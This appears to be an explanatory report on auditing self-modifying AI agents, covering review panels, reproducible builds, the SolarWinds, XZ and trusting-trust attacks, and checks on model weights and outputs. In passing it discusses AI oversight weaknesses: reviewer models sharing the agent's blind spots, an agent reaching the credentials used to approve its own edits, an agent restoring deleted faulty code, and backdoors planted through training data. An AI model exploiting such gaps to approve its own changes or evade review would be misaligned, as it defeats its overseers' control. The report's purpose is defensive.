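B is the body, which holds the code, prompts, tools, policies and tests, so it roughly corresponds to the harness. S is the private state, such as memories and credentials. R is the external model that does the reasoning. A human custodian controls which changes enter the body.

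An OurArk agent can change its own body, or it can serve as the source for a new agent with a separate identity and history. A program called Genesis creates the new agent in six steps.

1. Genesis checks that the parent's repository has no uncommitted changes, records the full identifier of its current commit, and works out which files and exact versions of outside software belong to the body.
2. It copies the files, changing names and paths to suit the new agent.
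3. It writes the new agent's identity, purpose, generation and direct parent.
4. It sets up an independent repository and stages the files.
5. It installs the outside software and runs the test suite inherited from the parent. If a test fails, or the tests leave unexpected changes in the files, the process stops.
6. It makes the birth commit, and then a second commit that records the identifier of the first.

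Step 6 needs the second commit because a commit cannot practically contain its own identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents.

An auditor can identify the exact parent from the resulting record and can tell that the tests passed, because the birth commit can exist only if they did. The descendant starts with fresh private state, without its parent's memories or passwords.

The tests are part of the body, so an earlier self-edit may have changed them. A descendant inherits these tests along with any fault they missed in the parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, suspected faults persisted across dozens of generations. Genesis also renames things by substituting text, without parsing the programming language, and Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that the tests cannot guarantee that every rewritten file keeps its intended meaning.

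Genesis passed all 29 of its tests, which cover the creation of descendants, including a descendant of a descendant. Enoch, the agent published with it, passed all 753 of its tests, which cover its whole body. Genesis also created a new agent from the exact published commit of Enoch, and the inherited tests passed again. All of this ran without a live model, and tests that needed a model's answers used prepared ones. The results show that the machinery works as designed, but not whether Enoch's edits to itself are any good.

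Enoch is the fourth agent in a line. Lucy, the first, had an identity, a minimal runtime and tests. Adam could also run as a service and adopt later changes from a parent. Seth added the ability to work through task queues, and Enoch can propose and test changes to its own body. The evidence for this line is weaker than it would be for a new descendant, because the line predates the format Genesis now uses to record parents and births. Lucy, Adam and Seth are also private, so outsiders can inspect Enoch but cannot compare it with Seth, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's published diffs let readers compare a child with its parent.

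OurArk's records of tasks, edits and lineage are not tamper-evident, so someone with write access could alter an entry without leaving a trace. The code is better protected because Zhao and Zhao published the full identifier of the Enoch commit they tested, and anyone who downloads it can confirm that the files are the same. Signatures would help protect the account of why a change happened and who agreed to it, as would an entry in a transparency log when the decision is made.

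### Who may approve a self-edit

In Ouroboros, a panel of models can approve an ordinary self-edit without a person reading it. Enoch works on a separate copy of its files, runs its tests and publishes the result for review. A human then decides whether to merge it. If a later update fails its health checks, Enoch goes back to the previous version.

The main argument for the panel is the volume of changes. Hope has been committing nearly seven a day for months, and a person who had to read them all might soon approve them without much thought. Models don't tire and can read every line each time.

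They can, however, make the same mistakes as the agent, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a quarter of the flaws, and any one of them can block an edit. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw with probability

0.25³ ≈ 1.6%

If each model misses 25% of flaws, but 15% of flaws are invisible to all three and the other misses are independent, the panel misses about 15% of flaws. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would barely help.

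The choice of reviewers therefore matters more than their number. *Ouroboros*, the documentation for the original version of the software, names o3, Gemini and Claude as reviewers, from three different companies. In version 4.18.3 of the later desktop software, an owner who had set up only OpenAI's models could get a panel in which the agent's main model filled all three places. By version 5.3.0 the usual fallback was the main model once and a lighter model twice, and version 5.8.1 kept it. The main model also does the agent's own reasoning, so one of the three reviewers was the same model that wrote the edit. A quorum rule cannot detect this, because three verdicts still arrive. The record should name the model behind each verdict.

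A human merge adds a reviewer who doesn't share the model's training and records a name that an auditor can ask about. But people also miss errors, particularly in a long diff from an agent that is usually right. Zhao and Zhao have not measured how much work the reviews take, so it is hard to know whether their arrangement could keep up with Hope's pace.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises that none of the automated reviews built into Claude Code "should be a release gate on its own". *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes a project that works this way, in which agents may comment on a proposed change but cannot approve or merge it. The agents convert old chemistry software, and they also write and revise their own instructions. One agent moved material out of the file that every session loads, cutting that file from 243 lines to 176. Another diagnosed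 a defect it had introduced and added a rule to prevent that kind of defect.

This seems the better arrangement for an agent like the mail-order company's, which changes far less often than Hope. A panel could reject poor edits first, and a person would read the rest, giving most attention to prompts, permissions and anything that affects the reviews. The person's approval is meaningful only if the agent cannot approve its own edits in their place. Enoch's code-writing process has broader file access than Zhao and Zhao think a production system should allow, and an agent with such access might find the credentials its custodian uses to merge. The company should keep those credentials on a machine the agent cannot reach.

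## Debian's reproducible builds and the compiler that compiles itself

A reviewer who approves a self-edit reads source code, but the company's servers run a package that a build machine made from that code. The build can introduce changes that the reviewer never saw. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this problem since 2013 because most Debian users install ready-made binaries (compiled programs). Their solution is to let outsiders repeat each build and compare the results bit for bit.

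According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), only 24% of packages were reproducible in Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013. Repairs to a few shared build tools raised the share to 67% by January 2014.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Rudra (2026) points out in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* that the usual causes of differences between builds are mundane. They don't affect what the software does, but any difference changes the digest, and nobody can tell from a digest whether the cause was a date or a backdoor. Debian's developers therefore have to remove the harmless differences first.

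| Cause | Effect on the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into a manual page or archive | Pass the tool a fixed date taken from the source, in a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | An archive holds files in whatever order the disk returned them | Sort the names before packing |
| Paths | The compiler stores the name of the directory it ran in | Build in the same directory, or substitute a fixed name |
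| Locale and time zone | Sorting and date formats follow the machine's regional settings | Fix the language setting and use universal time |

Other causes turn up one package at a time. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a package whose output varied with the version of the operating system's kernel on the build machine. It also describes grep, a text-search tool, which one server could reproduce and another could not. The grep build downloads translations from the internet, so its result depends on the day it runs.

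Developers provoke such faults with disorderfs, a file system that deliberately returns inconsistent results, such as file lists in shuffled order. Another tool, diffoscope, unpacks two outputs and shows where they differ. When developers cannot fix a build, they can run strip-nondeterminism on the finished package to remove some of the variation, though Reproducible Builds considers this a temporary workaround.

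### Who repeats the build

When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it writes a .buildinfo file, which describes the build environment, including the versions of the other packages it used. The service reproduce.debian.net reads this file, recreates the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the copy in Debian's archive. Anyone can run the same software, rebuilderd, on their own machines.

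An older Debian service builds each package twice under different conditions and compares the results. Gevers, of Debian's release team, calls this a stress test and argues that users care more about whether someone can reproduce the binaries they install. Only a comparison with the distributed binaries can expose a compromised build machine.

The two services have different success rates. Reproducible Builds reported that in mid-2026 the stress test succeeded for 95.4% of the packages in forky, the next Debian release, on ordinary PC processors (36,485 packages, against 1,256 that built but did not match). On reproduce.debian.net, Rudra found a rate of 98.29% in May 2026, but only for packages that are the same on every type of processor. Many of these contain scripts or documentation and no machine code, so they are probably easier to reproduce.

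Debian made reproducibility a condition of release in the same month. On 10 May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the project's software had begun blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that have stopped being reproducible, from entering "testing", the branch that becomes the next release. Maintainers can still ask for an exception.

Users can also require that packages be independently reproduced before they are installed. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a program that intercepts each download on a Debian machine. The program installs a package only if a chosen number of independent rebuilders have signed attestations that they reproduced it. Every dependency of the package must meet the same condition.

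### SolarWinds: clean source, altered output

SolarWinds makes Orion, a network-monitoring product that many US government agencies used. In 2020, intruders added a backdoor to Orion through the company's build server. They installed a program that CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated, describes as a tool for inserting the backdoor without alerting the developers. It worked in three steps:

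1. It watched the server for the start of an Orion build.
2. It replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor.
3. It waited for the compiler to finish, then restored the original file.

The program also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, because a failed build might have led someone to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an update, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounts. The malicious code was in Orion from March 2020, but nobody detected it until December, according to the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021).

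A developer who read the source after the build would have found nothing wrong, and the signature was valid because SolarWinds really had signed the file. But a rebuild from the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different file. Wheeler calls the attack exactly the kind that reproducible builds counter, in *Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds*.

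That is right, but a mismatch would have meant little unless the builds were already reproducible. Orion's source was not public, so SolarWinds or a contracted auditor would have had to do the rebuilding. A rebuild on the infected server could have repeated the attack and produced a match.

### XZ: the same bad input for everyone

Several Linux systems load liblzma, a library from the XZ compression program, into the server that handles remote logins. In March 2024 a software developer noticed that logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to a backdoor in that library. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows that the backdoor had two parts in different places.

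Most of the malicious code was in XZ's public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing. It did nothing there because the lines that extracted and ran it were in a build script that appeared only in the release tarballs, the archives that a maintainer packs and publishes for each version. An XZ maintainer using the name Jia Tan had built and signed these tarballs.

Debian built XZ from the tarball. A rebuilder who started from the same tarball in the same environment would have obtained the same backdoored library and reported a match. The rebuild would have correctly shown that Debian's build machine had not tampered with the library, but the malicious code was already in the tarball.

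*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building XZ twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and comparing the two libraries. Malka's first attempt found no difference because the backdoor activated only during builds of Debian or Red Hat-style packages, and he was using NixOS. After he set a variable by hand to trigger the backdoor, the library from the tarball was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The method detects a change in the source only if the change affects that particular build.

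Comparing the tarball directly with the repository is difficult because legitimate tarballs also contain many extra files. The tarball for a later, clean version of XZ adds a 26,434-line configuration script. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a post on Optimized by Otto by a Debian developer who audited the package, concludes that a diligent engineer importing the compromised version could not reasonably have spotted the trigger.

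In March 2026 Debian announced debaudit, a service that compares its source packages with the original projects' releases and Git repositories. Such checks are useful because about 8% of the original source archives in Debian's development branch could not be matched exactly to the project's own, according to a January message to Debian's developers, *Re: Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026). But Debian's XZ source would have matched the project's official tarball perfectly, and that tarball was malicious. If Jia Tan had also put the trigger in the repository, Malka's two builds would have matched too, and the only remaining check would have been a careful reading of the code.

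### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilders who all use the same corrupt compiler will also agree with one another. A compiler turns source code into a binary. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an older binary to build each new version. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this dependence:

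1. Add a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, make it accept a secret password.
2. Add another rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules into the output.
3. Compile this source once and install the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. Delete both rules from the source.

The source code is now clean, but anyone who compiles it has to use the corrupt binary, which puts both rules back into each new version of the compiler. A reviewer could read every line of the compiler and the login program without finding a trace of the attack.

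### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

In a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this attack, so Malka goes too far in calling it "completely undetectable". The test, diverse double-compiling, requires another compiler of different origin.

Call the suspect binary A, its published source S and the other compiler T. Let X(S) stand for the binary that compiler X produces from source S. In the simplest case, an earlier copy of A compiled S to produce A.

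1. Check that A can reproduce itself, so that A(S) = A. Thompson's corrupt compiler would pass this check too.
2. Compile S with T to get B = T(S). The bits of B will differ from those of A because T generates machine code in its own way, but B should do what S prescribes.
3. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C = B(S).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same program. They must produce the same output from the same input, so

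C = B(S) = A(S) = A

If A is Thompson's compiler, it contains the two hidden rules. C does not, because the rules were in neither S nor T, and the comparison fails.

When an older compiler, the parent, built A, the tester compiles the parent's source in step 2 and then uses the result to compile S. The tester therefore needs a record of the parent's version and a copy of its source.

It also assumes that T compiles the source correctly, which rules out source that depends on features T lacks. T can have bugs, or even its own backdoor, provided they do not affect this compilation in the same way as the suspected attack. The tester also has to trust the machines and the comparison program.

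Finally, the compiler's output must depend only on its input. Malka rebuilt the basic toolchain from 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection and found that GCC, a widely used free compiler, was consistently not reproducible from 2017 to 2021.

A match proves that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S to find out whether it is safe. A mismatch needs investigation before anyone blames an attacker, because ordinary bugs can also cause differences, as they did in Wheeler's first trial, on a small compiler called tcc.

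Bootstrappable builds reduce the problem by starting from a binary small enough for a person to inspect. Malka describes a chain that starts with 357 bytes and builds a simple assembler (a program that translates basic machine instructions), then a better one, and eventually a modern C compiler. Another route starts from the Unix shell, the standard command interpreter. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from readable source with any standard shell. Pnut's developer, Laurent Huberdeau, argues for using the shell in diverse double-compiling.

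In the same mailing-list discussion, Purdie (2020) quotes a four-stage plan by Wheeler. It starts with making important programs reproducible and getting independent parties to check them, and ends with checking compilers. This order makes sense for an agent's operator too, since the attackers of SolarWinds and XZ did not need to corrupt a compiler.

### Repeating the package

Debian's method works for the step where the mail-order company's build machine packages the agent's edits as version 42. The company should rebuild version 42 on a machine the agent cannot reach, starting from the commit the reviewers approved. If both builders instead start from an archive that version 41 uploaded, they could produce the same unreviewed file, as happened with XZ.

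The company will probably need to do some work before the digests match. Many agents are Python programs, and *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026), summarised in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), covered 12,180 popular Python releases. Two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When the researchers ignored differences they judged harmless and counted only rebuilds from equivalent source, the match rates were 60.2% and 78.9%.

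Containers are reproducible less often. Oreofe Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps*, which the February report covers, tested 2,000 software projects with Docker build instructions. 56% could be built, and only 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes to the build setup.

Old releases can also be hard to rebuild, because the software they depend on can disappear. According to the July report, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and missing dependencies explained most of the failures. Of the versions that built, 94% were still identical. The company should therefore keep copies of everything version 42 needs, or an auditor may be unable to rebuild it a few years later.

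### Reviewing the agent's edits

Wheeler's test cannot check the step from version 41 to the new code. It relies on the source determining exactly what the compiler must output, but different code could resolve the same complaint about failed order searches. A mismatch between two attempts would prove nothing, so the company has to review the edits as it would any other change.

Thompson's problem does return in a milder form. The agent's code and prompts are readable, so the diff will show whatever version 41 adds to them, but it may not show why. Suppose a reviewer deletes the line that makes the search tool answer "no orders found" when the database fails, and the line is back in version 43. The agent may have restored it because of a note in its memory or a tendency in the model's weights. Deleting the line doesn't remove that cause, just as cleaning the compiler's source doesn't remove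 the corrupt binary. If the agent also trains its successor's weights, the problem is much closer to Thompson's, because weights are as opaque as a binary.

A second agent that uses an unrelated model can help with the review. It can read the diff or write its own search tool from the same complaint, and the company can run both tools on the same orders. When the database fails, one tool reports an error and the other reports that there are no orders, which shows the reviewer where to look.

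This is much weaker than Wheeler's test. Two identical files will behave identically on every input in the same environment, whereas a trial of two different tools covers only the inputs that someone tried. If a hidden fault affects one order in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random orders will reveal it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Someone who hid the fault on purpose would choose a rarer trigger. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes an early example in which a change to an operating system opened protected memory only in response to one specific input, so unlikely that random trials would almost certainly miss it.

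An independent agent is also harder to find than an independent compiler. Wheeler's compiler T only has to lack the hidden rules in A, which is likely if different people wrote it. Two language models can miss the same flaws, as the reviewers in Ouroboros may, so their agreement is some evidence that an edit is sound but cannot replace a reviewer's approval.

Wheeler's test could still apply to the program that packages each new version, if that program is part of the agent's harness. A corrupt packager could then insert itself into its successors, much as Thompson's compiler does. Packaging can be deterministic, so the company could repeat it with an unrelated program and compare the results. It would be simpler to keep the packager where the agent cannot edit it.

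## Signing model weights and repeating their outputs

The mail-order company can rebuild the package for version 42 but not the model inside it, because an outside developer trained the weights using data and hardware that the company doesn't have. The company can still check that its copy of the weights matches the one the developer released, and sometimes that a particular answer came from those weights.

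### How model signing works

A model usually comes as a folder containing its weights, split across several large files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. OpenSSF's model-signing format, OMS, covers the whole folder with one signature. The signing program computes a digest of every file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. It saves the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

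A user who downloads a signed model checks it in four steps.

1. The user obtains the model's files and the signature file.
2. The user tells the verification program whose signature to expect. In the command given in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this means naming the signer and the login service that vouches for the signer's identity.
3. The program computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.
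4. The program checks the signature on the manifest. If the developer signed through Sigstore, it also checks the signer's certificate and looks for an entry in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

The second step is easy to get wrong because an attacker can alter the weights, write a new manifest and sign it under another name, and the signature will still be valid. The user therefore has to get the right name from somewhere other than the folder. For IBM's Granite models, the name is an email address, granite.preview@ibm.com, which IBM publishes with its instructions. IBM also tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. An added file could be dangerous because, as Google notes, attackers can use some model formats to hide program code in the saved model.

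Google released the first stable version of the signing software with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It recommends verifying a model every time it changes hands, including when someone uploads it to a public hub, builds it into an application or trains it further. The signature's guarantee assumes that nobody compromised the training machines. If somebody did, the developer would sign the altered weights, as SolarWinds signed its altered update.

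A signature on a model's weights also doesn't cover compressed versions of them. Operators often quantize weights, which means storing each number in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The compressed files have new digests, so whoever made them should sign them and state the digest of the original.

NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC Catalog. IBM signs Granite models but calls this an experimental feature that may change. Publishers that don't sign their models have little reason to say so, so the company has to check each model it uses for a signature. If it finds none, it can still record the digests of the files it downloaded, though digests alone don't show who made the files.

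### When the company has only a name

Suppose the company stops running the model itself and pays a provider to host one, which the agent calls by name through an API. The manifest of version 42 can list that name but not a digest of the weights, because the company doesn't have access to them. If the provider later assigns the name to a new model, the agent's behaviour may change without any change to the manifest.

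Hosted models sometimes differ from what customers expect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers and finds evidence that some supply a different model from the one they advertise. Differences can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens. It went undetected for weeks and produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

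A provider could issue a certificate that ties the name to a version. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed statements, each containing a digest of the one before:

1. The training statement contains a single digest that covers every document in the training data.
2. The weights statement gives the model's name, its version and a digest of its weights.
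3. If the provider has quantized the model, another statement gives the digests before and after, with the size of the error in each layer.
4. The deployment statement ties the digest of the weights to a key that will sign answers, and includes evidence from the hardware.
5. The signature on each answer covers digests of the request and the answer, the model's name and version, the digest of its weights and the time.

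With this system, a customer could notice a new model on the day it appeared, because the digest would change. However, the provider computes the digest, so it could secretly switch to a cheaper model and go on signing with the old digest, and a customer without the weights couldn't tell. The hardware evidence would prevent this only if it measured the weights that the server had loaded. The false signatures might still be useful later as proof of what the provider had claimed.

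The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, dated 31 March 2026, and has no official standing. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. This one was due to expire on 2 October 2026. According to Sharif, no production system was signing individual answers in this way when he wrote the draft.

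### Why retraining gives different weights

Even if developers published their data and training code, an auditor who retrained the model would almost never get a matching digest, mainly because floating-point addition can give slightly different results depending on the order in which numbers are added.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Imagine a machine that keeps three decimal digits and has to add 100 and seven copies of 0.4. The exact answer is 102.8, or 103 after rounding. If the machine works from left to right, it computes 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounds this to 100, and loses every 0.4 in the same way. If it divides the list among several workers, some of the small numbers meet each other first and survive:

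| Workers | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 and 1.6 | 102 |
| 4 | 100, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, then 101 and 1.6 | 103 |

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of GPUs sharing the job, and it can change how the result is rounded. GPUs keep enough digits that these differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences carry forward.

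*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different types of chip, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order in which the model sees its training data.

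The problem is growing as developers move to shorter number formats to save money. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how many of a model's predicted tokens changed when they split it across four GPUs instead of two. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many tokens changed as with the usual 16-bit ones.

### Training runs that others can repeat

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same bits again on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting them on different hardware too. Determinism is much cheaper:

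| System | Where the results stay identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software | Repeated runs with the same setup | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | Different numbers of GPUs, and both AMD and NVIDIA chips | 11.8–60.5% more time on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long |

The overheads are only roughly comparable because each project used a different baseline. The overhead of determinism also varies with the software. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one common component could reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of the loss through better scheduling.

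OPEN-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its developers fixed the order of every addition and published the training data, a digest for each training step and a full copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on one computer and compare the result bit for bit.

Repeating the entire run on one computer isn't feasible, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps, which requires coordination. The model trained on 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. If somebody had slipped undisclosed data into one step, 1,000 auditors who each checked a step at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Such a small addition could matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

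The slow arithmetic also limited how much text OPEN-1B could be trained on. It was trained on a tenth as much as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and does worse on benchmarks.

CertiSum avoids much of the cost by checking whether rounding occurs at all. In the example above, a machine that kept four digits would get 102.8 in any order. CertiSum uses the same idea for 4-bit training, in which the GPU multiplies short numbers and adds the products in a format with 24 significant binary digits. Measured in a suitable common unit, the products are whole numbers a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and so on. If

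Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum can run out of digits, whatever the order. CertiSum tests a quick upper bound on this total. It keeps the GPU's ordinary result when the test succeeds and computes the sum exactly when it doesn't. In the researchers' training run, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication. AMD and NVIDIA chips then produced identical weights, though the comparison lasted only 200 steps.

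These methods could be more useful for an agent that trains its own weights than for a model trained from scratch, because updating existing weights usually takes far fewer steps. The company could run the training in a deterministic mode and record the starting weights, data, random seed, software versions and GPU type. An auditor with the same equipment could then repeat the entire training run. This is one of the few ways to confirm that the weights came from the stated data, since nobody can tell by reading the weights file.

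### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with identical weights, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

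*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of whether a model repeats its outputs. The researchers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations presumably had nearly equal scores, so a slight difference in rounding could reverse their order. Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so the texts could then diverge further.

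A model can answer the same question about a late parcel differently depending on how many other people are using the server. To save time, the server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. A common explanation for the variation is that a GPU's workers finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same GPU gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

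Batch-invariant kernels solve this by dividing each sum the same way every time. For example, an ordinary kernel adding 1,000 items might use four blocks of 250 when it needs four workers, and divide the items differently when it needs fewer. A batch-invariant kernel always uses blocks of 256, which leaves 232 items for the last block. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

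The deterministic version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version, about 62% longer. SGLang, a popular program for serving models, soon adopted the kernels and reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

### Faster and stricter methods in 2026

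On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single deterministic request cut a batch's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower kernels. Its method generates text at full speed, checks the tokens with a repeatable calculation and redoes those that fail. Only requests that require determinism need this extra work. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable size, so it can keep using most of the fast kernels.

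It is also unclear which changes a "deterministic" mode covers. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, gave identical scores under such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B and the same kernels for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), the scores matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server split the prompt differently. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but "deterministic mode on" is too vague for a release record, which should name the model, the software version and the kernels.

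Vosti, the researchers' own serving software, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also proved mathematically that its scheduling and memory handling cannot affect the scores. The proof makes several assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. It covers one GPU and a fixed setup, so another type of chip may still give different bits. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, because software that always returned zeros would be deterministic, as Qin and colleagues point out.

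If a company runs its own weights, deterministic inference makes it possible for an auditor to rerun version 41 on the failed order searches and check whether it produces the same two edits. The agent would have to read the same inputs, including the results from its tools and perhaps the time of day. Storing the model's responses and replaying them, as Nakajima's software does, is easier, but a stored response could be forged. A fresh run that gives the same text is strong evidence that the stored response is genuine.

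### Checking an answer within a tolerance

If the provider and the auditor use different hardware, a demand for identical bits will fail honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test, Token-DiFR, that allows for rounding. The auditor needs a copy of the weights, so it suits openly published models that another company hosts. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed, and the provider generates an answer with it.
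2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. At each position, the auditor computes zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ for every token i, where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T the temperature and gᵢ a random number determined by the seed. An honest provider should have picked the token with the highest z, apart from rounding.
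4. The auditor measures the gap between the highest z and that of the provider's token, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Suppose the auditor's best token has z = 20.31 and the provider's token has z = 20.29. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but not a gap of 5. In the researchers' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

At a 1% false-positive rate, Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original after 300 tokens. Detecting milder compression, of the model's working memory rather than its weights, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. One honest serving program also differed from the reference about as much as the milder compression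 did. Someone has to decide whether to count that difference as noise, so the record should give the threshold as well as the result.

A related test compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. A serious weakness is that the test only shows that the text and snapshots match, not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and submit the resulting snapshots.

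Tolerances can also hide faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deliberately introduced five kinds of fault into the last stage of a calculation. Its checks never detected four of them, even when the fault corrupted every number in the output. A direct comparison of the inputs detected every case of tampering with them. Exact comparison is better where it is possible.

### Checking an API from its text alone

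Many APIs don't let customers set a seed, but *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model's weights. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, then adjusts for legitimate differences in settings by fitting a single temperature to the whole batch. Answers that are still very unlikely after this adjustment may come from another model. An audit of 200 answers costs less than 16 cents in API fees.

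In tests on 26 honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Detecting a provider that secretly used a substitute model for one answer in ten was harder. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, API-TAIL detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits.

API-TAIL did worst in the case most relevant to a release record, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform and run with ordinary user settings. It never detected the substitution when one answer in ten was replaced, and detected it in only 7% of audits when one in four was. When a provider moves a name from one release to the next, the difference between the models may be about this size. Every answer would then come from the new release, which should make the change easier to detect, but the tests did not go above one answer in four.

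*Real Money, Fake Models* measured the errors of two other identity tests under controlled conditions. LLMmap raised a false alarm in 3% of cases and missed 5% of substitutions. MET, which compares samples of text from two sources, raised a false alarm in 4.67% of cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. Detecting quantization from text is even less reliable, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that success depends on the model and the question.

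Nobody outside the provider has a closed model's weights to compare with, so the company can only test whether the service still behaves as it did before. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this by storing a profile of a model's answers to five questions and later asking each question 50 times. Across 16 models, including closed ones such as Claude, the test clearly distinguished every complete swap of one model for another from honest service. The company could store a profile when it approves version 42 and repeat the test each week. This would probably reveal a swap for a different model but might miss a small update.

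Weekly tests will also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%, so the company should repeat the test before it accuses anyone.

### Identical, within a tolerance, or only named

The release record should give the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each part, along with what an auditor needs to check it:

| Part | Honest claim | What the record needs |
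|---|---|---|
| Weights downloaded from a developer | Identical to the signed files | Digest of the manifest and the expected signer |
| Weights the agent trained | Identical to the approved file, and repeatable if the training was deterministic | Starting weights, data, seed, software and type of GPU |
| Answers from the company's own machines | Identical on the listed setup, if a rerun has confirmed it | Prompts, seed, serving software, kernels and type of GPU |
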